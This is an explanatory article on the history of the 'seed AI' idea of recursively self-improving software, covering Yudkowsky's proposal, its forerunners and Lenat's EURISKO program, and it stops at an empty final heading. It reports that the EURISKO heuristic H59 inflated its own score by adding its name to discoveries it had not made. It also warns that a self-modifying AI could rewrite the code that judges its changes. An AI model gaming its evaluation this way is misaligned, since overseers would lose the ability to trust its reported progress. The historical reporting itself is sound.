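# Seed AI: the late-1990s transhumanist proposal for a self-improving artificial intelligence

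## What is a seed AI, and who proposed it?

A seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that starts out less intelligent than the people who build it, but understands its own design well enough to improve it and uses each improvement to find the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American programmer and writer, named the idea and worked out a design for it in web documents and mailing-list posts between 1998 and 2001. He meant it as a practical project in which people would write the seed and it would then improve itself to human intelligence and beyond. Yudkowsky and his readers called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, and expected forecasts based on earlier history to fail after it.

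The shortest definition comes from Yudkowsky's (1999) strategy document *The Plan to Singularity*, which describes a seed AI as "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself to increase intelligence". It uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it becomes transhuman, which in this literature means more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky (1999) was more exact in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI*. He required that the program understand its own source code and be able to rewrite both this code and its own architecture, meaning the organisation of its mind rather than the knowledge and skills it holds. The cycle of self-improvement ends, he wrote, when the AI reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", his name for nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom. He added that all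 this takes self-awareness, but only in the sense that the program has a working model of itself, which is a separate matter from whether it would have any inner experience.

### Learning, rewriting, and improving the improver

The definition leaves out ordinary software that changes itself, such as a mail filter that learns to catch junk. Each time a user marks a message as junk, the filter gives more weight to the words in that message, and after some weeks it makes fewer mistakes. But the filter never changes the rule its programmer wrote for adjusting the weights, so it gets no better at learning from corrections.

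In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) classes programs that tune themselves in this way as weakly self-improving and notes that diminishing returns set in quickly once the easy gains are gone. Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2002 in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, where he called learning "weak" self-improvement because the process that does the improving is outside the thing it improves and does not itself grow stronger.

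A program can also rewrite its own code without improving. Some computer viruses alter their instructions every time they copy themselves, so that a scanner looking for a known pattern will miss them. The new code does exactly what the old code did. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification, and it is used mainly to hide viruses and make programs harder to reverse-engineer. It is easy to give a program access to its own source code, but a seed AI must also know how to use that access to improve itself.

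Yudkowsky wanted a program whose improvements make it better at improving itself, a property that researchers now call recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy gives the optimising compiler as an example of a program that falls short. Such a compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Given its own source code, it will produce a faster compiler. The first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, but after a few more rounds the gain falls to zero, because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations. A compiler would qualify if it used its first gain to work out a new kind of optimisation, and used that one to work out another. Buying more memory doesn't count either, on Yampolskiy's definition, though engineering a faster type of memory would. In 2015 he knew of no working program that qualified.

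In a reply to Yudkowsky, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes his shorthand for the difference between humans and a seed AI. Human beings are "A" optimised by "B", since evolution optimised them, while a seed AI is "C" optimised by "C". If people took control of their own genetics, A would be working on B, which works on A, but Yudkowsky thought even this was vastly different from a mind working on itself directly. Hanson rejected the contrast, pointing out that human cultures already change themselves to the extent that they choose what to teach their young.

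### The Extropians list

Hanson and Yudkowsky had their argument on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. Transhumanists believe that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, above all ageing and death. The philosopher Max More helped start the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the list opened in 1991. Its politics leaned libertarian. In his standard signature in 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he ran the BeOS operating system, typed on a Dvorak keyboard, voted for Libertarians and was "Heading for Singularity".

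The guest list for a 1998 debate gives some idea of who took part in such discussions. Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, organised the debate about the Singularity as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had described it. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names all 34 people he invited to comment. They include the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, the programmers Hal Finney and Mark Miller, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous. Yudkowsky was also on the list, as were I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, two of the scientists whose ideas lay behind the debate. Thirteen of the 34 sent comments, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join in on the Extropians list.

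Science fiction influenced this group's thinking. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) went through the ways humans might go on living alongside superintelligences, rated the plausibility of each, and for several named the novel that depicts the resulting world. One scenario, which Yudkowsky rated "not plausible", comes from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where the laws of nature permit superhuman thought only towards the edge of the galaxy.

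The AI of the late 1990s offered little support for any of this. For much of the 1980s companies had sold expert systems, programs built from if-then rules that engineers obtained from human specialists, but the market had since shrunk. In *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky called the promise to replace human experts "the shiny sparkly minefield of AI". IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, worked but were small. One of the best known, which Yann LeCun and his colleagues described in 1998, read handwritten digits and had about 60,000 adjustable connections, whereas large language models have billions.

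Yudkowsky's own verdict on the field, again in Hanson's quotation, was "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". His wins were

- Hearsay II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s
- David Marr's theory of vision
- neural networks
- Copycat, a program that found analogies between strings of letters
- EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that revised its own rules of thumb.

Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights made up most of the progress, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this plainly false and concluded that many small insights must matter as well. Lenat had drawn the same lesson from EURISKO and gone on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, piece by piece. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Lenat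 was wrong, since Cyc had achieved none of its major goals.

Both men had a case, given the evidence available in 1998. Cyc, a large store of facts, had disappointed, but its failure did not show that a few deep ideas would be enough. The disagreement matters for seed AI because a small group might be able to write a program that finds the next insight if intelligence comes down to a handful of them. If intelligence is mostly an accumulation of small pieces, the seed would have to contain many of them before it could start improving itself.

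### The forerunners

Most of the idea was older than the Extropians list. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it, rather than try to write an adult's. Like a seed AI, Turing's machine would start below adult human level, but it would learn from teachers, and he did not propose that it redesign its own brain.

In work on self-reproducing machines published posthumously in 1966, John von Neumann argued for a threshold of complexity. Below a certain size, an automaton that builds other automata can produce only simpler ones. Above it, the process can become explosive, with every machine able to build others that are more complex and have greater potential than itself. Von Neumann was thinking about construction in general and did not tie the threshold to intelligence. He also seems to have been the first to speak of an approaching "singularity"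 in human affairs. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recorded the remark, and Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, cites it but cautions that von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind.

The central argument comes from Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1951 he wrote that a machine would probably go from inferior to superior to man once it could do its own programming. The most often quoted version of the argument is in his 1965 paper, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which could then do the same. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that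 somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument is short, and it assumes a machine that already surpasses every human when the intelligence explosion begins. The argument doesn't cover how anyone would build such a machine.

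Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to the later proposal. In a 1966 passage that Yampolskiy reprints, Minsky predicted that a rapid evolutionary process would begin as soon as people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and that the machine would improve both itself and its model of itself. He did not require the program to match a human being first, and its model of itself looks much like the self-understanding that Yudkowsky later insisted on. But the passage gives no account of how to write such a program.

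Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, put a timescale on the runaway in his 1985 paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*. He assumed that computers improve faster when more research effort goes into them. Once a machine can do the work of the whole computer science community, a fixed yearly budget buys more research effort every year, because the machines keep getting cheaper. Each doubling of capability then takes less time than the one before, and in his model capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which he called the "infinity point". This runaway, too, begins well above the level of a single human researcher.

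Vinge brought these ideas together in 1993 and gave them the name that stuck. His essay describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He expected the decisive step in AI to surprise even the researchers who took it, perhaps while they were adjusting some parameters, so his forecast gave them no plan to work from.

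Yudkowsky's first addition was an explicit starting point below human level. In his contribution to Hanson's debate, he compared the program to an acorn, which does not have to be a tree. In *Singularity Analysis*, he guessed that the self-improving AI would stall for a while, then leap from somewhere short of human ability straight past human level. Good and Vinge had looked to human equivalence as the milestone, but Yudkowsky made it a point on the way. This was attractive in practice because nobody in 1998 knew how to write a program as intelligent as a person, and a much less intelligent seed would leave human programmers with less to do.

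Yudkowsky's other addition was a design that divided the AI's mind into parts, with a chapter on each: modules for particular domains, a world-model to join them together, symbols and memory, and goals. In June 1999 a list member, Emlyn O'Regan, asked whether he had started to build it. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* that he had been thinking about it a lot. He explained that before anyone could begin, there had to be an Internet capable of running such an AI and a community of programmers capable of writing it, so for now he was designing a programming language.

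The self-improvement loop was not new, and Minsky had already left out the requirement of human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky's contribution was to base an engineering project on the low starting point and try to say what the program would contain. That starting point is also the part of the proposal most open to objection. Yampolskiy reports an argument that self-improvement would need more than human capability just to "get the ball rolling". If that is right, a seed AI is no easier to make than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Seventeen years after the first design, Yampolskiy still considered it an open problem whether a system at any level can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

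### The documents and the name

Yudkowsky started writing in response to an objection from Max More. In his comment for Hanson's debate, More granted that human-level AI would come at some point but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky, who was eighteen, tried to list the properties of a self-improving AI that were relevant to this question, then decided that the list should be a separate page.

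Yudkowsky announced his page *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) on the evening of 7 September 1998. It was 210 kilobytes long and, by his own account, about half complete. He released it as a temporary version so that people could use it in the debate. The announcement offered several alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "Applied Theology 101: Fast Burn Transcendence". About an hour later he followed it with *Singularity Analysis* (1998), some 65 kilobytes of conclusions drawn from the longer work, with replies to More, Hanson, Vinge and others. Two minutes after that, he posted extracts to the list.

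The term is probably a few weeks older. On 17 August, Hanson (1998) told the list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that the thirteen invited comments were already online. Yudkowsky's comment uses the phrase "seed AI", but he revised the text at some point, so the surviving wording may date from after August.

On 24 November 1999, in *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that he had coined the term. He was objecting to another member of the mailing list, Rob Harris, who had dismissed the fear that a seed AI might turn on humanity. Harris answered that he had seen "Seed AI" discussed on a philosophy list about eight months before, and had taken it for a fashionable name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Two days after his first message, Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Re: seed AI* that he had published the term before that discussion, and that artificial-life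 researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. The dates favour Yudkowsky, since the discussion Harris remembered would have taken place around March 1999, half a year after *Coding a Transhuman AI*. However, members of the mailing list had agreed to keep its early years private, so the public record cannot rule out an earlier use there.

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote of "self-enhancement", and the phrase "recursive self-improvement" became common later. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) credits the newer phrase to Yudkowsky's 2007 book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where it is part of the definition of a seed AI.

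Yudkowsky revised almost everything between those dates. *The Plan to Singularity* carries copyright dates of 1999 and 2000. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a new 180-kilobyte version of the design on 18 May 2000, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." That July he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, and he then added a note to the *Plan* warning that much of it was obsolete. He published another revision of the design in 2001 as *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

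*Singularity Analysis* survives as a mirror copy, partly because a notice let anyone reproduce it if they omitted nothing, marked their changes and linked to the original. The same mirror has *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of what supporters of the project believed, and version 1.0.10 of the *Plan*, last modified on 25 April 2001. The first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* is harder to find. Its announcement and table of contents are in the list's archive, and passages from it appear in *Singularity Analysis* and in members' posts. O'Regan, for example, copied out a paragraph on Marr's theory of vision to ask about it.

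*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints the exchange over Vinge's essay in a book, with comments by eight of the participants, including More and Hanson but not Yudkowsky. He may not have minded the omission much, since he had by then declared everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete.

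## What had EURISKO shown about self-improving programs?

Proponents of seed AI could cite one working program, EURISKO. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it "the best existing example of a seed AI", and of any AI. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University started the project in 1976. By 1982 the program had written some of its own rules of thumb, designed the winning fleets for two national wargame tournaments and found a new building block for microchips. But it had needed a great deal of help from Lenat, and its attempts to rewrite its central control code had always produced bugs.

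### AM and the falling hit rate

EURISKO grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, traces AM to Lenat's disappointment with an earlier program that could perfectly reproduce one famous piece of software but do nothing else. Lenat decided that having a target made the job too easy. He wrote down what a researcher in elementary mathematics might know, then let AM run to see what it would do.

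AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and some 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a record with labelled slots for such things as its definition, examples and worth. AM also kept an agenda, a list of possible tasks in order of priority. It took the top task and applied the relevant heuristics, which filled in slots, created new concepts or added tasks to the agenda. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM later reached a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

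After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent. It was defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that his heuristics, which he had written for sets, were of little use for numbers. He added some new ones by hand, and the share of good concepts rose slightly. He next wanted a program that could find new heuristics for itself.

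### How a heuristic could rewrite another heuristic

EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as its concepts, as records with slots, so it could do anything to a heuristic that it could do to a mathematical concept. Lenat (1983) saw no need to separate rules from rules about rules.

Every record had a worth score between 0 and 1,000. In the wargame, the score for energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the guns useless. A separate score measured how useful the record itself had been to the program. For energy guns, this score fell from 500 to 400 because EURISKO had spent time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

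EURISKO had an agenda of tasks for each topic, such as games or number theory. It chose a topic and worked on it, usually for minutes but occasionally for days. It picked a task from the topic's agenda, then worked through the heuristics that might help. Afterwards it recorded the task's results and the time and memory used, and it could use other heuristics to learn from these records. Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, called heuristics "compiled hindsight".

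Lenat describes the rewriting of one heuristic, H12. It had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising any operator with such a record, so finding more general versions of H12 became a new task on the agenda.

Before running a heuristic, EURISKO applied a quick test of whether it might be relevant, then a more careful test of whether it was. H12's quick test was a list of conditions joined by AND. When the new task came up, one of the heuristics that applied to it changed the AND to OR, producing a variant, H12′, that passed the quick test much more often because it had to meet only one of the conditions. But the change gained nothing, because the variant passed the careful test no more often than before and the quick test took just as long to run.

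EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another was never to generalise the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too broad, so EURISKO gave each one only a certain chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the rule about the quick test.

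This is the kind of loop the seed AI proposal depends on, because the episode left EURISKO slightly better at editing heuristics. But it had learned only to avoid two kinds of bad edit.

It had also taken Lenat six years to get that far. He first applied AM's heuristics to one another, with terrible results. Each heuristic then consisted of two large blocks of code, an IF and a THEN, some more than a page long, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. So Lenat split the blocks into many specialised slots. Many heuristics printed something at the end, for instance, so he made a slot for that. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO eventually added slots too, about one new kind for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat had done most of the work of making the heuristics easy to improve.

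### The tournaments and the circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose. Lenat had never played the game. He entered its rules as 146 new concepts and gave EURISKO a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from.

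EURISKO then simulated about 10,000 battles, according to Johnson. After each battle, it compared the two fleets and formed several general rules, each of which would explain the result. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and had them fight each other. The process took 1,300 hours of computer time.

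The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human entrants had about 20 fast, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle EURISKO's fleet lost 50 ships and destroyed all 20 of the enemy's. Lenat took this fleet to the national tournament in San Mateo, California, over the July 4 weekend of 1981 and won all six rounds, mostly because his opponents gave up.

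Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes in the rules, few of which would apply to real ships. For example, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The general strategy was also within a human player's reach, since a similar but less extreme fleet took second place.

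The 1982 tournament is better evidence that EURISKO had learned something. The organisers changed the rules to close the loopholes and, Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only a week or so beforehand. In 1981, EURISKO would have needed more time than that to arrive at a winning fleet. But it still had the general heuristics it had learned that year, including one for choosing designs close to an extreme but not at it. This time most of its ships were fast and had no armour, and it won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

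Earlier learning seems to have made later learning faster here, which is what a seed AI would need. But Lenat also had another year's experience, and he reported no run on the 1982 rules without the old heuristics, so it is unclear how much they contributed. He did report such a comparison in another domain, a simulation of animal evolution. Progress was rapid when learned heuristics guided the mutations and almost absent when the mutations were random. One such heuristic made two features likely to change together if they had done so in earlier successful animals.

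Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO about 40 per cent. He reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He insisted that neither could have won alone. The program had produced all the innovative designs, but it would have wasted much time on errors that he spotted.

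The work on circuit design was more practical. Lenat and James Gibbons, an expert on microchips at Stanford, had EURISKO look for devices for chips with several layers of components. It quickly rediscovered standard parts such as the MOSFET, the transistor in most modern chips. Gibbons thought it was working in too much detail, so they had it work with the paths along which current flows instead of the movement of charges. A heuristic that favoured symmetry then led to a simple device that computes two logical functions at once, NAND and OR. The search took about ten times as long as the fleet designs had, and only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Johnson mentions one less convenient find, a new memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist in it.

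### Where the improvement stopped

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 that Lenat agreed were interesting. Eleven of these were useful new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought that mathematicians might have left too little that was easy to discover.

EURISKO's hardest test as a would-be seed AI was its own code. Lenat gave it descriptions of 200 common functions in Lisp, the programming language he had used, and of about half of its own functions. The Lisp functions included EQUAL, which checks whether two things have the same contents, and the faster EQ, which only checks whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO found that the two were related and began swapping one for the other throughout its code. Replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless and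 replacing EQUAL with EQ mostly introduced bugs, but occasionally a swap improved the program.

EURISKO could sometimes improve its heuristics, but it could not improve the main loop, which chose topics, tasks and heuristics. Lenat had also stored this loop in a form that EURISKO could edit, originally so that the program could improve it. Its changes "always resulted in bugs", which he put down to its poor grasp of programming and of learning.

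Some heuristics gained credit without earning it. H59, one of the first that EURISKO wrote, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. It turned out that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. *Beyond Fixed Representations (2026)*, a paper on open-ended AI, describes such heuristics as parasites that captured the criterion used to score them.

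This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small section of code that the rest of the program could not change. That solution is awkward for a seed AI, which is meant to be able to redesign all of itself. If it can rewrite the part that judges its changes, it may raise its score without improving.

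### Why AM had seemed to work

By 1983 Lenat had changed his mind about AM. Its definitions were short Lisp programs, and it made discoveries by making small changes to them. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible mathematical idea. Such changes often work because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes stopped producing anything sensible.

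Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, examined where the meaning in the discoveries came from. Lenat had blamed AM's decline on a lack of new heuristics. He now thought that AM's early success had owed much to a lucky match between its programming language and the concepts it explored, and that AM declined when the language no longer suited those concepts. With the new slots in EURISKO, he tried to create such a match deliberately.

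Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made a more basic complaint in *AM* (1984). They used the program AM to illustrate a habit in AI research of building large, impressive-looking programs without always stating clearly what theory they contain. AM performed impressively, but its obscure techniques made it a poor foundation for anyone else's work. Bobrow had already made a similar complaint to his colleague Lenat in a private message, *Your Paper on Heuristics* (January 1981). He objected that a draft read like a funding proposal, with so much advertising that he could not tell exactly what the results were.

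The computer scientist Tom Dietterich accepted that AM had shown interesting and novel behaviour, but called it a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. This criticism matters more for the seed AI argument than doubts about whether the discoveries were real, because a proponent needs to know how much of the progress came from the program's own improvements. Lenat's results don't separate those improvements from the effects of his choice of language, his hand-written concepts and his daily weeding. Haase, who was building a successor at MIT, observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, yet no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

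### Two explanations for the stall

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO's "great acknowledged lack was the ability to program new domains". He took this as a precedent for a bottleneck, a level at which self-improvement stalls until something new arrives. He thought an AI could write new abilities for itself if it understood its own architecture, but could otherwise only make its existing parts more efficient.

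The record partly supports him. Lenat had to type in the 146 Traveller concepts, and EURISKO never managed to improve its main loop. But it did more than tune what it had been given. When its descriptions of circuits became unwieldy, for example, it replaced the single slot for parts with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. EURISKO made this modest change to its architecture without understanding its design as a whole.

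Lenat concluded that EURISKO lacked knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a hand-made store of common sense. The 1983 paper shows signs of this view. Lenat was not surprised that EURISKO learned very little about its users, because it had no deep model of how people behave. He also wrote that until a machine could match people's breadth of insight and stock of analogies, it would do best in fields they had barely explored. In Traveller, EURISKO even benefited from having no common-sense ideas about what a fleet should look like.

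The two explanations overlap, since a program that knows little about programming can hardly program new domains. But Lenat set out to remedy the problem by supplying general knowledge of the world, while Yudkowsky wanted to start with an understanding of code.

### The lost code

Yudkowsky regretted that nobody could examine EURISKO for themselves. He wrote in the *Plan* that if the source code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. Lenat had kept the code to himself, and later said he no longer had a copy.

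EURISKO's source code turned up in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes searching for file names from Lenat's thesis, which told readers which files to take if they wanted to steal AM. The search led to an online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected Lenat's folders while he was alive, but they were now open and contained AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes" on Medley, a revived version of the Lisp system that Lenat used.

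So the program survives and runs. White_Flame does not report that anyone has repeated the fleet designs or the circuit discoveries, and the files may not match the version that won the tournaments, because Lenat ran that one on Xerox machines. But with working code, someone could try the experiment that Lenat's critics wanted and have EURISKO design a fleet without anyone removing bad heuristics every morning.

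## How was a seed AI supposed to work?

Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI, which he named Elisson, divided its mind into modules. One module would deal with source code and others with subjects such as cause and effect. Together they would give Elisson the understanding of its own program that EURISKO had lacked. Yudkowsky set this out in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had expanded to 343 kilobytes by September 1999. Its table of contents, his summaries in *The Plan to Singularity* and *Singularity Analysis*, and his answers to readers on the list are enough to reconstruct an outline of the design.

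Yudkowsky's (1998) announcement, *SITE*, gives the page's table of contents. The page had chapters on the four abilities each module supplied, on adaptive code, and on self-awareness and will. It also introduced the AI, worked through a sample thought, and described the advantages of a machine over a human thinker. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps", where "Power" is Vinge's word for a superhuman mind.

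### The modules and their four abilities

Yudkowsky's one-minute explanation in the *Plan* is that a domain module, which he shortened to "domdule", lets the AI represent, notice, understand and invent things in one domain. A small repair job shows how the four abilities work together in a domdule for source code.

Suppose a hurried programmer writes a program to find duplicates in a list of 10,000 names. The program uses two loops, one inside the other, to compare every name with every other name, which takes about 50 million comparisons.

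To represent this program, the module needs data structures for the list, the two loops, the comparison, and the nesting of one loop inside the other. A text editor stores the same program as a string of characters, with no data structure for either loop.

The AI notices things through codelets, small pieces of code that attach simple facts to the representation. One codelet might record that the inner loop restarts for every name, and another that the list never changes while the program runs. A third might predict that doubling the list will quadruple the number of comparisons. At this level the AI can also take simple actions, such as moving or deleting a line.

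To understand the program, the AI has to connect these facts to purposes and to the knowledge in its other modules. The inner loop's purpose is to find out whether a name has appeared before, and comparing it with every other name is only one way to do that. The AI might notice a resemblance to a librarian who looks for a book by walking along every shelf instead of using the card index.

Inventing means starting from the goal and designing something that meets it. To find duplicates in a list of 10,000 names, the AI could keep a table of the names it has already seen, arranged so that looking up any name takes roughly one step. It would then need 10,000 lookups instead of 50 million comparisons. It could run both versions on some test lists to check that they found the same duplicates.

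EURISKO had noticed something of this kind when it found the link between EQ and EQUAL in its own code, but it didn't understand why a particular line used one rather than the other.

Yudkowsky's idea of building complex features up from simple ones came from David Marr's theory of vision. Marr proposed that the brain turns a flat image into a model of solid objects in stages, each extracting higher-level features from the one before. An intermediate stage, which he called a "2½-D" sketch, records surfaces as the viewer sees them. When O'Regan asked about this theory in June 1999, Yudkowsky credited Marr with inventing domdules in advance, but said that a seed AI needed "2.5D code" rather than 2.5D vision.

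Three months later another list member, Matt Gingell, told Yudkowsky that the design looked much like classical AI, with modules full of specialised knowledge around a central world-model. Yudkowsky replied that the modules contained codelets, not knowledge. He said their domains were things like causality, similarity and reflexivity (the AI's ability to reason about itself), rather than subjects such as cars or the French Revolution.

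Programmers could still add modules for narrower subjects. The *Plan*'s examples include cash-flow analysis. A programmer would describe how cash flow behaves, and the existing modules would supply the planning, the predictions and the search for better designs. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies in other domains, it would soon be able to look for them in cash flow.

Yudkowsky used "world-model" to mean the combined contents of all the modules and the relations between them, not a separate central component. In the example of the duplicate names, the code module represents the loops, the causality module links the inner loop to the program's slowness, and the goal system, which decides what the AI is trying to achieve, contains the goal of making the program faster. Together, these pieces and their connections make up the AI's model of the problem.

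Making the connections was a large part of the difficulty. Yudkowsky planned to begin with a simplified AI that was not a seed AI, in which human programmers would label each codelet so that the rest of the system could use it. Even then, he expected that two modules might work together only if the programmer of one had known about the other. A more advanced version would learn the links itself by studying which representations were similar or varied together. But many things vary together by accident, so the AI would still need a way to tell useful links from coincidences.

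### Code as the AI's native environment

O'Regan also asked whether Yudkowsky would give such an AI a simple simulated space with a few objects in it, or start with the harder problems of three-dimensional vision and natural language. Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs a sensory environment to ground its thoughts, which means connecting its symbols to things it can perceive. But he said it didn't need an artificial one, because it already had code, which he called the most "elegant, beautiful, complex domain" people had ever found.

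People were less suited to working with code. The visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, assembles points of light into a face for a sighted painter. Programmers have no such help, and in the *Plan* Yudkowsky compared them to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the AI the equivalent of a visual cortex for code, a "codic cortex".

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) insisted that the analogy was exact. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line should do and builds up an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader eventually loses track of the code and starts reasoning from an idea of what it is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would see all the code and its higher-level features at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

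One of Yudkowsky's examples concerns pointers, which are stored memory addresses. A program may crash if it uses a pointer without checking whether the pointer is empty. The codic cortex would perceive the missing check as directly as the eye perceives an edge. It would also perceive whether something elsewhere in the program guaranteed that the pointer was never empty, which would make the missing check harmless. Yudkowsky thought even this was too rigid to be true perception, so he suggested simulating each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, to build a statistical picture of what the line did.

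The codic cortex would perceive code but not write it. The AI would perceive that a program was modular without having modularity as a goal, just as people can see that a knife has a sharp edge before they think about what the edge is for. The module's job was now narrower than in the *Plan*: it would represent code and notice its features, while higher layers of the mind would do most of the understanding and inventing. Yudkowsky warned that those layers would never be flexible if programmers wrote them directly as code.

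By this standard, an optimising compiler has no codic cortex and Deep Blue has no chess cortex. Deep Blue evaluated positions one at a time and, as far as Yudkowsky knew, never looked for patterns that recurred across the millions of positions in its search. It could also play excellent chess by itself, whereas he thought a sense could do nothing useful without a larger mind to form concepts from what it perceived.

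The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, later published *Singularity and the codic cortex*, an essay disputing the value of such an organ. It quotes a later passage in which Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with this sense might beat people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. The essay accepts that computers can do the bookkeeping of programming very quickly, but argues that the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about. It considers this "AI-complete", meaning that it takes the whole of human-level intelligence. It adds that an AI of average human ability would know nothing about how AI works, because the average person knows nothing about it.

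This objection is stronger against the forecast than against the codic cortex itself, because Yudkowsky had already assigned the invention of new designs to the higher layers, outside the cortex. In the example of the duplicate names, better perception would expose the wasteful loop, but thinking of a lookup table requires knowing what the comparisons are for. Neither side had an experiment to show how much of a programmer's difficulty comes from losing track of the code and how much from having to think of something new.

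There is also some doubt about how rich an environment code is. *Sensory modality for code*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, calls code pretty simple compared with what people can do with sight and hearing. It begins with the example of a camera that tracks the ball in robot soccer, to show what a sense for a simple environment might involve.

### Can "better" mean anything inside the code?

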